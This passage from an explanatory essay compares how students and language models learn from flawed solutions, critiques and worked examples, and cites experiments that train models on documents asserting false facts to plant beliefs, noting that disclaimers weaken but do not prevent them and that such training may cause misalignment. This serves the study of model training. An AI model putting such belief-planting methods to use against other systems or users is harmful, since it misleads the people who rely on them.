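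That may be right, but the wrong solutions probably also came from harder problems. When another model sorted the mistakes in the mathematics data, it put 71% of them in a category called "evaluation system". If that refers to errors in the grading, many of the solutions labeled incorrect were correct.

These scores also don't measure side effects. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training models on facts that contradict what they already know can cause misalignment, which broadly means behavior that their developers don't want. Training on wrong mathematics might not do this, but a mathematics test can't show that it is harmless.

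### Why a student would probably not benefit

In studies of erroneous examples, students are usually told that there may be a mistake, or are shown the correct solution later. These studies don't show what would happen to students who saw only wrong solutions and thought they were right, but there are good reasons to expect a worse result for those students than for the models.

Suppose one of Tom's classmates has never seen an equation with brackets and studies ten solutions like his. She has no reason to doubt that 5(y + 1) is 5y + 1, and will probably learn this as the rule. VanLehn's work shows that children can pick up wrong rules even from correct arithmetic. The models in these experiments, by contrast, could already solve many of the problems, and they were trained on tens of thousands of solutions with different mistakes. Correct steps recur across such a collection, while any particular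 mistake is fairly rare.

If this is right, a model should learn a mistake that appears consistently in its training data. The Sheeran experiment fits, because all 10,000 documents made the same false claim. So training a model on 26,000 solutions that all contain Tom's error would presumably teach it that error, though none of these studies tested this.

The difference between people and models is probably greatest for beginners. A mathematics student who could already calculate the long product might learn a useful trick from the solution that ends in 503/2. Chandra and colleagues also point to children who grow up speaking a language more regularly than their parents, who make inconsistent mistakes in it. These children hear a huge number of sentences, so they are more like the models than a student with a worksheet is.

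### When the mistake is only context

In nearly all of these experiments, the false or flawed text was part of the training target. In critique training, the wrong attempt is usually context, and the model learns to produce the comment or correction. The results therefore don't show that critique training teaches models to repeat the mistakes they critique.

Other experiments suggest that moving a claim into the context makes a large difference. In a short experiment outside the paper, Mayne and colleagues put a paragraph describing the false claim in the user's message, which the model read but was not trained to write. They still trained the model to write a whole document that treated the claim as true, but it did not come to believe the claim at all.

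Stewart Slocum and colleagues did something similar in *Believe It or Not* (2025). During training, they gave the model instructions that listed a set of false facts, identified them as false, and told the model to pretend they were true. When the researchers removed the instructions, the model did not hold the false beliefs. Disclaimers on documents, by contrast, weakened the beliefs but didn't prevent them.

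The penalty may also explain this. Suppose that without any context, the model gives "Sheeran" a probability of 1% as the name of the winner. The penalty is −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6. If the claim is already in the prompt, the probability might be 95% and the penalty only about 0.05, so training changes the weights very little. A general warning that "the following story is invented" doesn't lower the penalty in this way, because it doesn't help the model predict who won.

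A related method makes models rely more on their context. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on documents about many false facts, where each document starts with a tag containing its fact. The more facts the researchers used, the more readily the model treated a new fact in its prompt as true.

Training the model on the judgment itself also helps. Penman had a copy of the model answer questions with a prompt saying that the planted claims were fictional, then trained another copy to give the same answers without that prompt. The second copy was also learning from the false documents, but it treated the claim about Sheeran as false in at least 90% of its answers, compared with 22% after training on documents with warnings. This method is called distillation, and Kapusuzoglu and colleagues used it with critiques.

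None of these experiments used critiques of a model's own mistakes, so applying their results to critique training is an inference. A direct test would train one copy of a model to write Tom's attempt followed by his teacher's note, and another copy to write only the note. If the first copy more often left the 1 unmultiplied in new equations, the cause would be the mistake in its training target.

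Critiques can still put errors into the training target, by quoting the attempt or by being wrong. The results on negation suggest that "5(y + 1) is not 5y + 1" is a safer way to write a critique than "The following line is wrong: 5(y + 1) = 5y + 1". Adding the correct line should help further.

### Do models have a cognitive load?

Cognitive load theory explains why worked examples help students, and there is a reasonable case for applying it to models too. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and can do only a limited amount of computation before writing each token. Examples in the prompt also often help weak models more than strong ones, much as worked examples help novices more than experts, and irrelevant details make the examples less useful.

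Cognitive load theory claims that searching for a solution uses up the working memory a student needs for learning. This depends on the student searching and learning at the same time, but training a model separates the two. In supervised fine-tuning, the model doesn't search, because the training data already contains the solution. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its attempts first, and a separate calculation then adjusts the weights. A longer search takes more compute, but it doesn't reduce the memory available for that calculation.

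Weak models may need demonstrations for a different reason. Suppose a model gets all eight of its attempts at Tom's equation wrong. Every attempt scores 0, so none is better than the average and training on them changes nothing. A demonstration gives the model something to learn from. Cognitive load theory also predicts that beginners need examples, so finding that weak models need them doesn't support the theory over this simpler explanation.

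Examples that should overload a beginner are a better test of the theory. Yu and colleagues trained models on correct solutions of three lengths. The longest solutions averaged about 9,000 tokens and were full of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", because the model that wrote them tried and abandoned ideas along the way. These solutions contained much of the searching that worked examples are supposed to spare students.

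| Model | Short solutions, 426 tokens (%) | Medium, 1,337 tokens (%) | Long, 9,062 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 22.8 | 42.8 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 29.3 | 47.5 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.9 | 39.2 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.3 | 29.2 | 30.3 |

All four models scored highest after training on the longest solutions. The theory would predict the opposite for students, but length wasn't the only difference. The short solutions came from a different source, and the models trained on them once instead of three times. The models trained on long solutions also wrote much longer answers on the test, which gave them more room to find their mistakes.

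One result looks more like overload. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, scored 26.5% after training on medium-length solutions but only 20.9% after training on long ones, so small models may be unable to make good use of very long solutions. But small models have fewer weights, which limits what they can do at any time, not just while they are searching for a solution. Cognitive load theory is a decent source of ideas for experiments on models, but similar results can have different causes.

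### Motivation, attention and time

Kluger and DeNisi's explanation for harmful feedback has no obvious counterpart in training. Tom might stop reading his teacher's note because it embarrasses him, whereas the training procedure adjusts the weights by the same formula whether the note is kind or cruel. The tone can still matter, because a model trained to write cruel notes will probably write them.

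Students also decide what to pay attention to, and most of Renkl's students skimmed the examples without explaining the steps to themselves. A model can't skim in this sense, because training computes a penalty for every token of the target text. But the experiments with warnings show that a model can learn to predict a sentence without using the information in it.

Hypercorrection has a parallel in models, since the standard penalty also pushes hardest where the model was most confidently wrong, but the causes differ. Surprise and prior knowledge probably cause hypercorrection in people, whereas the extra push in models comes from the penalty's logarithm, which developers can remove. Yu and colleagues tried a penalty of −p, which pushes much less on very improbable pieces. With Qwen3 4B, this raised the score from 22.8% to 37.4% for short solutions but lowered it from 45.6% to 40.5% for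 long ones. Developers can therefore choose whether to correct confident mistakes more strongly, and the best choice depends on the training data.

Forgetting works differently too. A model's weights don't change between training and a test, so a week's delay makes no difference. Further training can change them, as it did when the model's answers went from denying the eruption of Vesuvius to affirming it. The closest equivalent of a delayed test is therefore a test after the model has been trained on something else. Few comparisons of critiques and demonstrations include such a test.

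The most practical difference is in the resources that learning takes. Worked examples save students a lot of time, which is often the best argument for them. A student who spent a minute on each would need about 370 hours to read the 22,000 correct solutions in Yu and colleagues' experiment once, and the models went through them three times. Developers care less about the number of examples than about the computing power needed to write them and train on them. Writing critiques may require a stronger model to read and comment on each attempt, although developers can reuse the comments to train other models.

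The choice of training data also affects what a model costs to run. After training on long solutions, Qwen3 4B wrote answers about 19 times as long as after training on short ones. A student who learns from a longer explanation may take slightly longer to solve the next equation, but a developer pays for the extra length every time someone uses the model.
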